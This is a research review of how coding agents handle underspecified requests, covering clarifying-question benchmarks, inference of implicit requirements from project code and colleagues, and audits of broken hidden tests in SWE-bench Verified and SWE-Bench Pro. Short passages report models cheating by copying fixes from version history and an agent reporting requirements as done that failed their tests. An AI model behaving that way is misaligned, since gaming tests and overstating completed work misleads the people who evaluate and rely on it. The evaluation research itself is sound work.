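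The agents did better when they were told that details were missing and were required to ask about them. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full reports. The two older Claude models reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Most of these models were therefore weakest at noticing that details were missing. Llama 3.1 also asked poor questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds. Claude Sonnet 4 typically explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. With 4.03 questions per task, it learned roughly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.02.

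The simulated user was unusually helpful because it could also name the files that needed changing, which a real user often could not. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained this information in only 12% of tasks. DeepSeek-V2 obtained it in 31%, and solved 13.2% of those tasks, compared with 4.6% of the rest.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the job of noticing gaps to a separate agent. One agent explores and edits the code while a second reads the record of its work and decides whether to ask the user something. Both ran on the same model inside OpenHands, a program for running coding agents. The tasks were again underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified. A technical article, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives the results along with the baselines:

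| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Underspecified, one agent that may ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Underspecified, separate agent for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair of agents recovered nearly all of the loss. They asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks (68.8%). On the other 156, they solved 120 and the agent that could not ask solved 121, so they lost almost nothing by not asking. These figures imply that the success rate on the 344 tasks where they asked rose from about 44% to 66%.

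Since the model was the same throughout, the single agent's lower score was not due to an inability to recognize gaps. It asked 43.9% of its questions in the last part of the work, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked mostly in the early and middle parts. Asking more questions is not enough to raise the score, however. Kimi K2.6 asked 8.71 questions per task when it asked at all, compared with 3.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got the same score.

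### Newer models ask better questions, with smaller gains

After building ClarifyCodeBench, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models on it in *CONTRA*. When GPT-5.5 was left to decide for itself whether to ask, 59% of its questions matched a key question, but together they covered only 15% of the key questions. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 45% and 32%.

Their own method, CONTRA, has the model list as many candidate questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each, and discard those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs per answer, and software runs all six on at least seven inputs. CONTRA keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for one answer give the same output and at least two of the three for the other answer agree on a different output. This requirement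 filters out differences caused only by bugs. ClarifyGPT has no such check. Across four models, only 17% of its questions matched a key question, compared with 45% for CONTRA.

The candidate lists contained most of the key questions after about four rounds. So these models can identify the gaps, but they also list many other things, and picking out the questions that matter is harder. The questions left after filtering covered 50% of the key questions on average, and those that CONTRA asked within its limit of five covered 38%.

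With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised coverage of the key questions from 15% to 37%, but raised pass@1 only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, pass@1 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Evidently, either GPT-5.5 fills in most of the missing details correctly or the tests don't depend on them, and some of its failures may occur because the problems are hard. The paper doesn't report these models' scores with all the key answers supplied, so it doesn't show how much asking better questions could still raise them.

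Questions help more when the request leaves out more information. Edwards and Schuster's approach added more than eight points over a single agent on SWE-bench tasks, where the summaries left out nearly everything useful. On ClarifyCodeBench, it added 1.2 points for GPT-5.5 and slightly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. In *ClarEval*, where the requests were degraded even further, the technical article reports a pass@1 of 8.94% for ambiguous requests and 89.02% after clarification.

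*SWE-Clar* tests the newest models on 100 tasks drawn from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. It instructs the agent to question a simulated client before starting, so it measures how well agents ask questions and use the answers, but not whether they would notice the gaps unprompted. A second model checks the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees them. After the conversation, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%. One unmet requirement fails a whole task, so the lower second scores don't necessarily mean that the models were worse at building the software than at learning what the client wanted. Across nine models, the two scores were closely correlated (0.89). In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton tested models on 285 long tasks with details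 removed. The failures that varied most between models were asking poor questions, asking too many questions and misreading the answers.

### Asking with a test instead of a sentence

People may find it easier to judge an example than to answer a question about a rule. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder on this idea. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. It then scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

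score = (smaller of the numbers that pass and fail) / (larger of the two)

Suppose that six of ten programs for removing duplicates keep one copy of each number and four drop every repeated number. All ten pass a correct test on [1, 2, 3], so its score is 0/10 = 0. The test below scores 4/6, or 0.67:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]
```

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. It discards the four programs that fail the test if the user accepts it, or the six that pass if the user rejects it. The user can also mark a test as undefined if the program doesn't have to handle that input. Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder misses any reading of the specification that none of the programs follow.

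Fifteen people, six from industry and nine from universities, tried the tool. On each of three tasks, they had to find the one correct program among several faulty ones. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw all five programs with no tests, and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two tests. With the tests, they also reported less mental effort, and the time they took did not differ significantly. However, the researchers had picked tests that would remove one or two of the faulty programs, so the participants had fewer programs left to choose from. In practice, the model's tests may not be as useful.

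In a third version, users had to write the expected output themselves, and the success rate was 64%, not significantly better than without tests. Edge cases caused some of the trouble. One task was to find the smallest number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the completed test accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. This mistake makes the tool discard every correct program. Simulated users don't make such mistakes, so experiments that rely on them probably overstate the benefit of asking. In one such experiment, a reference program answered in place of a user, and GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one test and to 83.7% after five.

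### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up the user's time, and a model that asks about everything is not much use. If p is the probability that the model's default reading is right, and the user's answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

Suppose a user needs 30 minutes to discover and fix a wrong guess, and 2 minutes to read and answer a question. If the model's guess has a 90% chance of being right, guessing takes up 3 minutes of the user's time on average, so the model should ask. If the chance is 95%, the average falls to 1.5 minutes, and the model should guess. The break-even probability is 1 − 2/30, or about 93%.

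The question may be a bad one. If there is only a 50% chance that it addresses the gap, the expected time saved at p = 0.9 drops from 3 minutes to 1.5, and the question is no longer worth asking. A model that asks poor questions should therefore ask fewer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats timing similarly, in terms of how much the information is worth when it arrives. Late and repeated questions bring less benefit.

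The larger difficulty is that p, the probability that the model's reading is right, is unknown. In Jia and colleagues' vowel example, 90% of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed a wrong reading. Using that share as p would put the expected loss from guessing at 3 minutes, but acting on that reading would certainly waste the full 30. When all the samples agree, the estimate of p is 1, so under the rule the model never asks, however serious a mistake would be.

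Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It is also impossible to tell from the data how many gaps Claude Code missed, because nobody knows what the users' requests left out.

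Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave each model 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and a Gemini model in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, so asking more often did not guarantee success. Because the models also differ in other ways, these results don't show that asking did harm.

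If the user is away, waiting for an answer can delay the work by hours. The agent can instead guess, finish the work and list its guesses for the user to check. Agents don't do this well by default. Fang and colleagues looked at the decisions Claude Code mentioned in its final messages on 40 tasks from Python projects. Only 2.9% of these mentions explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what the alternative was. The share rose to 46.3% with an add-on based on CONTRA, which has a second model review the changes independently.

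In one demonstration, Claude Code was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for fetching web pages, and reported that it had finished. The add-on then listed five decisions. One was to leave the library's minimum requirements unchanged, although Brotli support needs a newer version of another package. Users with the older version would go without Brotli and get no warning. The list took 90 seconds and cost $0.17 to produce.

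## Inferring unstated requirements from existing code and colleagues

A coding agent working in an existing project can often fill gaps in a request without asking anyone. Neighbouring code shows how the project has handled similar cases, and documentation and instruction files state its conventions. The version history records the reasons for earlier changes, and colleagues' messages contain decisions that are not reflected in the code.

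All of this can supply implicit requirements, which the request does not state but the accepted solution must meet. As before, I(d) is the set of programs that satisfy the request d. If E is the other evidence in the project, then I(d, E) is the set of programs that fit both d and E. The evidence settles a point if every program in I(d, E) handles that point the same way.

### Nearby code and written rules

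Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates such as web pages, has many small functions called filters. Suppose someone asks for a new filter that returns the middle item of a list, and doesn't mention empty lists. Ordinary Python code raises an error when it takes an item from an empty list. Jinja's existing filters do something else, as in this simplified version of one of them:

```python
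def first(environment, items):
    try:
        return next(iter(items))
    except StopIteration:                  # there was no first item
        return environment.undefined("No first item")
```

The filter that picks a random item likewise returns an "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result and behaves according to the user's settings. The new filter should presumably do the same, so the neighbouring code shows how to handle an edge case that the request didn't cover.

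But the pattern has limits, since a filter that adds up numbers can sensibly return 0 for an empty list. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the Jinja example to present RepoNorm, a tool that infers a project's unwritten rules. A language model proposes a rule after reading a few functions. RepoNorm then checks the rule against a defined part of the code, looks for counterexamples, and narrows the rule at most once.

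Without other instructions, agents mostly copy the nearest code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on four open-source projects, varying which of two error-handling patterns appeared in the local code and which in a sibling part of the project. In 960 trials, 948 solutions passed the hidden tests, and all 945 that could be classified followed the local pattern. Agents followed the local code less consistently, 85% of the time, when choosing the format in which a server wraps its replies.

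Copying the local code works well if that code is a good example. If it follows an old pattern that the maintainers are trying to remove, the agent spreads that pattern, and tests that accept either pattern won't catch the mistake. An explicit rule in the project's instruction file did steer the agents away from the old pattern.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md give coding agents lasting instructions for a project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, reports that 74.4% of the projects it covered had rules about code conventions. The evidence on their usefulness is mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files written by developers slightly raised the success rate, files written by a language model slightly lowered it, and costs rose by about 20%. A generated file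 may mostly repeat what the agent could have found in the code.

### Gaps in real requests

Most of the experiments on asking questions removed details from complete descriptions. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead kept real requests as written and looked for what was missing.

One of the requests concerns OpenRefine, an open-source program for cleaning up messy data. Someone reported that it removed spaces from the ends of values when importing TSV files, which are text tables with tabs between the columns. It did this even with trimStrings, the option for trimming spaces, turned off. The accepted fix stops the parsing library from trimming by default:

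```java
// settings for the TSV parser only
settings.setIgnoreLeadingWhitespaces(false);
settings.setIgnoreTrailingWhitespaces(false);
```

The code to change is in the TSV branch of a general importer for delimited files. An agent could easily change the behaviour for all such files, including CSV. The implicit requirement is that CSV import must not change.

The bug report mentions only TSV, and other people may rely on how CSV import works now, so an agent has some grounds for inferring that CSV import should stay unchanged. The agent can also test whether CSV import has the same fault by importing a value with a space at each end from a CSV file with trimStrings off. If the spaces survive, there is nothing to fix. If they disappear, CSV import has the fault too, and the bug report doesn't settle whether to fix it.

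To build the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 requests, each paired with the change that developers accepted for it. They kept 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. Ten experienced software engineers told the team what information developers need before they start, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. GPT-5.4 then examined each request alongside the code and the accepted change, and wrote questions and answers about what the request left implicit. Another agent checked these, and two authors reviewed all of them.

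The requests average 301 words, yet each leaves an average of 4.53 points implicit. They fall into six categories:

| Category | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| Functional intent, such as the scope of a fix | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 |
| Technical context | 0.72 |
| Business semantics | 0.60 |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 |

Zhou and colleagues ran three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice per task. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of tasks, and each task took 8.5 minutes and cost $1.59. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax-M3, resolved 17.8%.

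### Attributing a failure to a stage

GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed run, along with the reference answers and a reference plan, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. In the OpenRefine task, an agent that set out to change both formats would fail at understanding the requirements. One that limited the change to TSV but planned to edit the wrong part of the code would fail at planning. If the plan was right but the agent set the wrong option, it would fail at code generation. Timeouts and similar problems went into a separate class.

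Failures to understand the requirements were the most common type for most combinations, at 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Code generation failures accounted for 7.4% to 37.4%, and planning failures for 5.5% to 17.8%. Together, requirements and planning failures accounted for 46.7% of runs, or about two-thirds of all failures.

The model's labels matched the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failed runs, so the true rate of agreement could be from about 81% to 97%. The labels are accurate enough to support the broad ranking, but not small differences between agents.

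The rule has a larger effect on the results. If an agent overlooks an implicit requirement and also writes a bug that would have failed the tests anyway, the run counts only as a requirements failure. So the 24.5% to 46.0% is not the share of runs that would succeed if the agent had known the requirements. The human reviewers' agreement doesn't address this problem, because it concerns how to apply the rule.

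Comparisons between agents give another reason for caution. Codex and Claude Code, both running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, resolved nearly the same share of tasks, 40.5% and 39.3%. But requirements failures made up 26.4% of the Codex runs and 40.5% of the Claude Code runs, while code generation failures made up 23.9% and 7.4%, respectively. Since the model was the same, either the surrounding software changed how it failed, or the two programs leave records that lead the judge to different conclusions.

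The judge also checked how many of the reference points for planning appeared in each record. OpenCode had the lowest coverage of the three programs. Its records included only 43.8% of the locations to change, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code. Yet OpenCode had the highest average success rate, by a narrow margin. An agent can evidently do the right thing without leaving clear signs of it in the record, so it hasn't necessarily missed the points that the judge can't find there.

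### Requirements scattered among colleagues

Some requirements do not appear in any code. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what is going on. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real project, across 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must collect requirements from colleagues and workplace records and resolve conflicts between them.

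According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the handoff averages a little over 200 words, the requirements for an assignment are spread over an average of six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, compared with 57 lines in SWE-RPG.

An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. The fail-to-pass tests are those that fail on the old code and should pass after the change. Among eleven models, the top three scored:

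| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and learned about 2% of the requirements they held. Claude Opus 5.5 sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the person responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues held. One reason was that it never returned to the question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

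Xuan also gave two models the complete requirements at the start. The share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but they completed no more assignments than before. With only eight completed assignments, the comparison could easily miss an improvement of a few points. Still, it shows that missing information was not the main obstacle to finishing a whole assignment. In Claude Opus 5.5's runs, 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement failed even though the agent knew the requirement. The agent also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests.

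These results seem to contradict SWE-RPG, where requirements were the largest source of failure. Part of the difference comes from how failures are counted, since SWE-RPG assigns a whole run to its earliest mistake and SWE-CoWork traces individual tests. The size of the tasks probably matters too. One missed requirement can be the only error in a 57-line change, but in a 3,000-line change, an agent that knows every requirement still has many chances to implement one incorrectly. It is also unclear how realistic the colleagues are, because another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them, and the paper doesn't compare its answers with those of real colleagues.

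Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It From Here*, had agents take over projects partway through, with the requirements scattered across earlier messages. The test used 37 requests from seven projects, and the agents received an average of 187 messages per request. Six combinations of model and agent program fully delivered 4.95% of the requested changes on average, and the best, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, delivered 4 of 37. Removing the irrelevant messages left an average of nine per request, but the average delivery rate fell to 2.70%.

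Supplying the correct requirements raised the success rate only to 8.11%. Nearly all the resulting projects still built, and 91% kept the older behaviour that the tests checked, but only 9% passed the test for the requested change. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble implementing requirements even when they have them. They may be right, but the rate could also be low because the tests depend on details missing from the supplied requirements, which were summaries and lists of settings. The agents also had only 30 minutes for each request.

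Newer models can do well at some work that depends on colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every duty without doing anything forbidden on 69.6% of the days, while thirteen of the models did so on fewer than 20%. These were general office tasks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to large programming assignments, but it shows that a current model can keep track of obligations through a day of interruptions.

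### Maintainers' standards and private code

Two other benchmarks come from companies that sell to this market and so have a commercial interest in how people see the problem. One is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would make a maintainer reject the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

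Some criteria cover requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing a bug in a sibling part of the code when the request describes the same bug in only one part. But in the OpenRefine task, the agent had to leave the sibling format alone. A fixed habit of making narrow or broad changes can't satisfy both benchmarks, so an agent has to check whether the sibling is faulty and then judge whether the maintainers would want it changed.

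Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on code they are unlikely to have seen in training, because it is private and licensed from companies. Success rates ranged from 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task can move a score by up to ten points.

In one task, an agent has to repair a billing system so that each business charges the right tax. An outside tax service calculates some of the amounts. If the service rejects a customer's address, the system must report this and still issue the invoice, but the instructions don't specify how much tax that invoice should show. Specific Labs requires every tested behaviour to be stated or "reasonably discoverable." The code may well make the amount clear, but it is private, so outsiders can't check.

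### Whether anyone could have inferred the requirement

A developer's accepted change is only one program in I(d, E). It may include choices that the request and the project left open, such as the name of a new setting. A benchmark that derives its implicit requirements from the change can turn these choices into requirements, so that an agent that chose differently appears to have missed something. A requirement was inferable only if the other reasonable programs in I(d, E) also meet it.

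SWE-RPG may have this problem. The model that wrote its questions and answers and the agent that checked them had both seen the accepted change. The paper describes no test of whether the questions could be answered from the request and the old code alone. In the agents' records, the judge found the points on functional intent most often, and those on interfaces, code structure and data structures less often. In Codex's records, for example, it found only 42.0% of the points on code structure and naming. Developers often have several acceptable options in these areas, so some of the missing points may have been impossible to infer.

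A high score can also be misleading if a model knows the missing details from its training data. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified. Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing recent changes that no existing benchmark used.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a better check for a benchmark in which requests arrive one after another. An auditor read only what the agent would have known before the next request and wrote down up to three directions the work might take before seeing the actual request. For each of the 147 later groups of requirements, the audit recorded separately whether the earlier material supported the general direction and whether it supported the exact behaviour that the tests check.

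Researchers could do the same for the OpenRefine task by giving ten developers the report and the old code and asking whether CSV import should change. If nine say no, an agent that changes it has reasoned badly. If they split evenly, the project doesn't settle the question, and the agent should ask.

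## When the hidden tests demand what the task never said

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take their hidden tests from the changes that each project's developers accepted. The developers wrote those tests to confirm that their own changes worked and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

A perfect test suite would pass every program in I(d, E), the set of programs that fit both the request and the rest of the project, and fail all others. Failing some programs in the set makes the benchmark's unclear specification look like a weakness of the model, and passing some programs outside it makes unfinished work look like success.

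### Narrow and wide tests

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The February 2026 audit re-examined 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every defect they reported. The reviewers found 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) defective.

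In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of one implementation and rejected other correct ones. In 26, they were too wide, meaning they checked functionality missing from the description. The remaining seven had various other defects.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. Someone complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have:

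```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):   # the hint is "str"
        self.a = a
```

They wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`. The hidden tests start with this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The developers had written a new function called get_annotation as part of their fix, but the description doesn't mention it. An agent could put the same logic in a function with another name, or add it to existing code, and the diagrams would be right, but the import would still fail and none of the tests in that file would run. Asking the user wouldn't have helped, because the person who complained about the diagrams couldn't have known what the developers would call their function.

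The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description points out that 0 is a solution whenever p divides a, and that the function misses it. But the developers' change dealt with three separate reports, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three reports. The first call below is the example in the description, and the second shows the kind of input that the description leaves out:

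```python
nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)   # 0 is a solution, because 17 divides 17*17
nthroot_mod(8, 3, 9)        # 9 is not prime; the solutions are 2, 5 and 8
```

In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two reports.

The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the defective ones would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to improve through sound tasks alone.

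However, a model could score above 83.6%. OpenAI describes the defective tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess what a narrow test expects. OpenAI also didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those tasks are evidently possible, but some of their tests may be narrow in ways that o3 happened to satisfy.

### Passing from memory

A model can also pass a defective task by reproducing an answer from its training data. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in that data, is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its projects are public and widely discussed.

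OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While reasoning about the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it passed. It could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, since Django's release notes for version 4.1 describe the change.

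To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the accepted fix or exact wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 recited word for word a code comment from an astronomy library. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this happened on, and a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when solving the task. The 31 solved tasks are stronger evidence that memory affects scores.

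A model's memory of the fixes could hide many ordinary failures. Suppose that a model scoring 80.9% passed 31 of the 82 defective tasks by remembering their fixes. It failed about 95 tasks in all, 51 of them defective and about 44 sound. Someone who knew only the score might blame the defects for nearly all the failures, though almost half were the model's own. Without its memory of the 31 fixes, the model would have scored 74.7%.

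### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that too in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Codex-based agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of 30% is a rounded figure between the two.

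The defects fall into four types:

| Defect | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (previously "narrow") | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified description (previously "wide tests") | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading description | Work that follows the description fails |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description. In a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

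The best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which no model could reach if 30% of the tasks were impossible. The two counts of broken tasks leave only 531 or 482 sound ones. Even if the best model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks by one count, or 105 by the other.

Low-coverage tests explain part of this. The agents put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in this category, and the engineers put about 69 (9.4%). That leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with some other defect. These figures are rough because the engineers often gave a task several labels.

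The remaining passes have several possible explanations. A strict test rejects only some of the correct solutions, and a model may choose the expected one by luck or by following convention. It may also have memorized the fix, although OpenAI found contamination to be much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had cheated by copying the fix from the project's version history.

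Weak tests may be more common than OpenAI's counts suggest. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each solution, an agent listed what the task required and wrote tests for anything it suspected was missing. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the solution under review failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task description called for the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions violated a requirement. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

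One of the violations is an edge case. The task was to let programs in a small scripting language assign to a list in steps, including backwards:

```python
a = [1, 2, 3]
a[::-1] = a      # copy a into itself in reverse order: [3, 2, 1]
```

The agent's code copied one item at a time into the same list it was reading from. It overwrote the 3 at the end with the 1 before copying the 3, so the result was [1, 2, 1]. The official tests only copied from a separate list. This task comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark built to avoid weak tests. Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of SWE-Bench Pro.

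The 33.2% is only partly corrected. Yao and colleagues reviewed only solutions that had passed, so they could remove undeserved passes but couldn't credit correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Their method assumes that a benchmark's tests never check more than the task requires, which is untrue of many tasks in OpenAI's audits.

### Was the requirement reasonably inferable?

In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI counted a description as underspecified only if the tests enforced something "not reasonably inferable". Its agents could read the rest of the project to distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from information that is missing altogether. They therefore judged the tests against the description and the project together, I(d, E), and not just the description, I(d).

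The Verified audit defined wide tests only by what the description leaves out, so some of its 26 wide tasks may include requirements that a skilled engineer could have worked out. Sympy-18199 is not one of them, because nothing in its description implies a need for the extra features.

It is hard to tell how well reviewers agreed on what can be inferred from a task. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for the Verified audit. For SWE-Bench Pro, it says the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, but this figure measures agreement on what was wrong with a task rather than on whether it was broken. The engineers found 249 of the 286 flagged tasks broken, yet OpenAI also says that "not broken" was not the most common label for any flagged task. It doesn't explain how the engineers classified the other 37.

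The engineers may have found more broken tasks partly because they had less context. OpenAI says they first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, and doesn't mention them exploring the project. An engineer who hasn't seen how neighbouring code handles a case is more likely to think the correct behaviour is unspecified.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, make the question easier to apply. They ask whether every correct fix would pass if it came from competent developers who work on the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task on this question from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means that the tests require one of several valid behaviours, such as an exact error message. A score of 4 means that they depend on how the developers wrote the fix.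 Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least 3.

They tested the method on 206 tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and past results. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with overspecified tests and 4 of the 94 sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. All the judging cost $94 in model fees.

Since the models couldn't see the project's code, they may have flagged some details that its conventions settle. On the four sound tasks they flagged, nearly all the leading agents had made the choice the tests expected. One choice was how to order a list after removing duplicates. The agents may have inferred the right choice or shared the developers' habits, but either way the omissions did little harm.

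In other cases, the context suggests different behavior from what the hidden test requires. The task django-16667 concerns a date-selection form field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The task description covers only fixing the crash, but the hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the existing code returns whatever the user submitted, so an agent that followed this precedent would fail the test.

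### Loosening the tests and grading again

The 30 best public entries on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the tests were at fault, because flagged tasks could simply be harder. Aggarwal and Hu checked by changing the tests and grading old solutions again:

1. They collected 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks. Each had failed at least one of the tests for the requested change, but none of the tests for existing behaviour.
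2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove only those requirements that the description left open. It could decline if it thought the tests were fair.
3. The edited tests had to fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix and on other solutions that had already passed.
4. The failed solutions then ran against the edited tests.

For comparison, they did the same with 417 failed solutions to tasks that neither model had flagged. In one version, they told Claude that the tests were fine but still had it loosen one requirement.

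| Tasks | Instructions to Claude | Solutions that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | Loosen if needed, with the reasons for the flags | 61% |
| Flagged by both models | Loosen if needed, without the reasons | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen if needed | 0% (Claude declined every time) |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |

The large difference between flagged and unflagged tasks is good evidence that overspecified tests had rejected many correct solutions. But the judgements were not independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged tasks and edited the tests. The 29% also shows that loosening a fair test lets incorrect solutions pass. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of them, the solutions that Aggarwal and Hu inspected passed the looser test because they fixed the reported case, but they missed a related edge case that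 the original test had covered.

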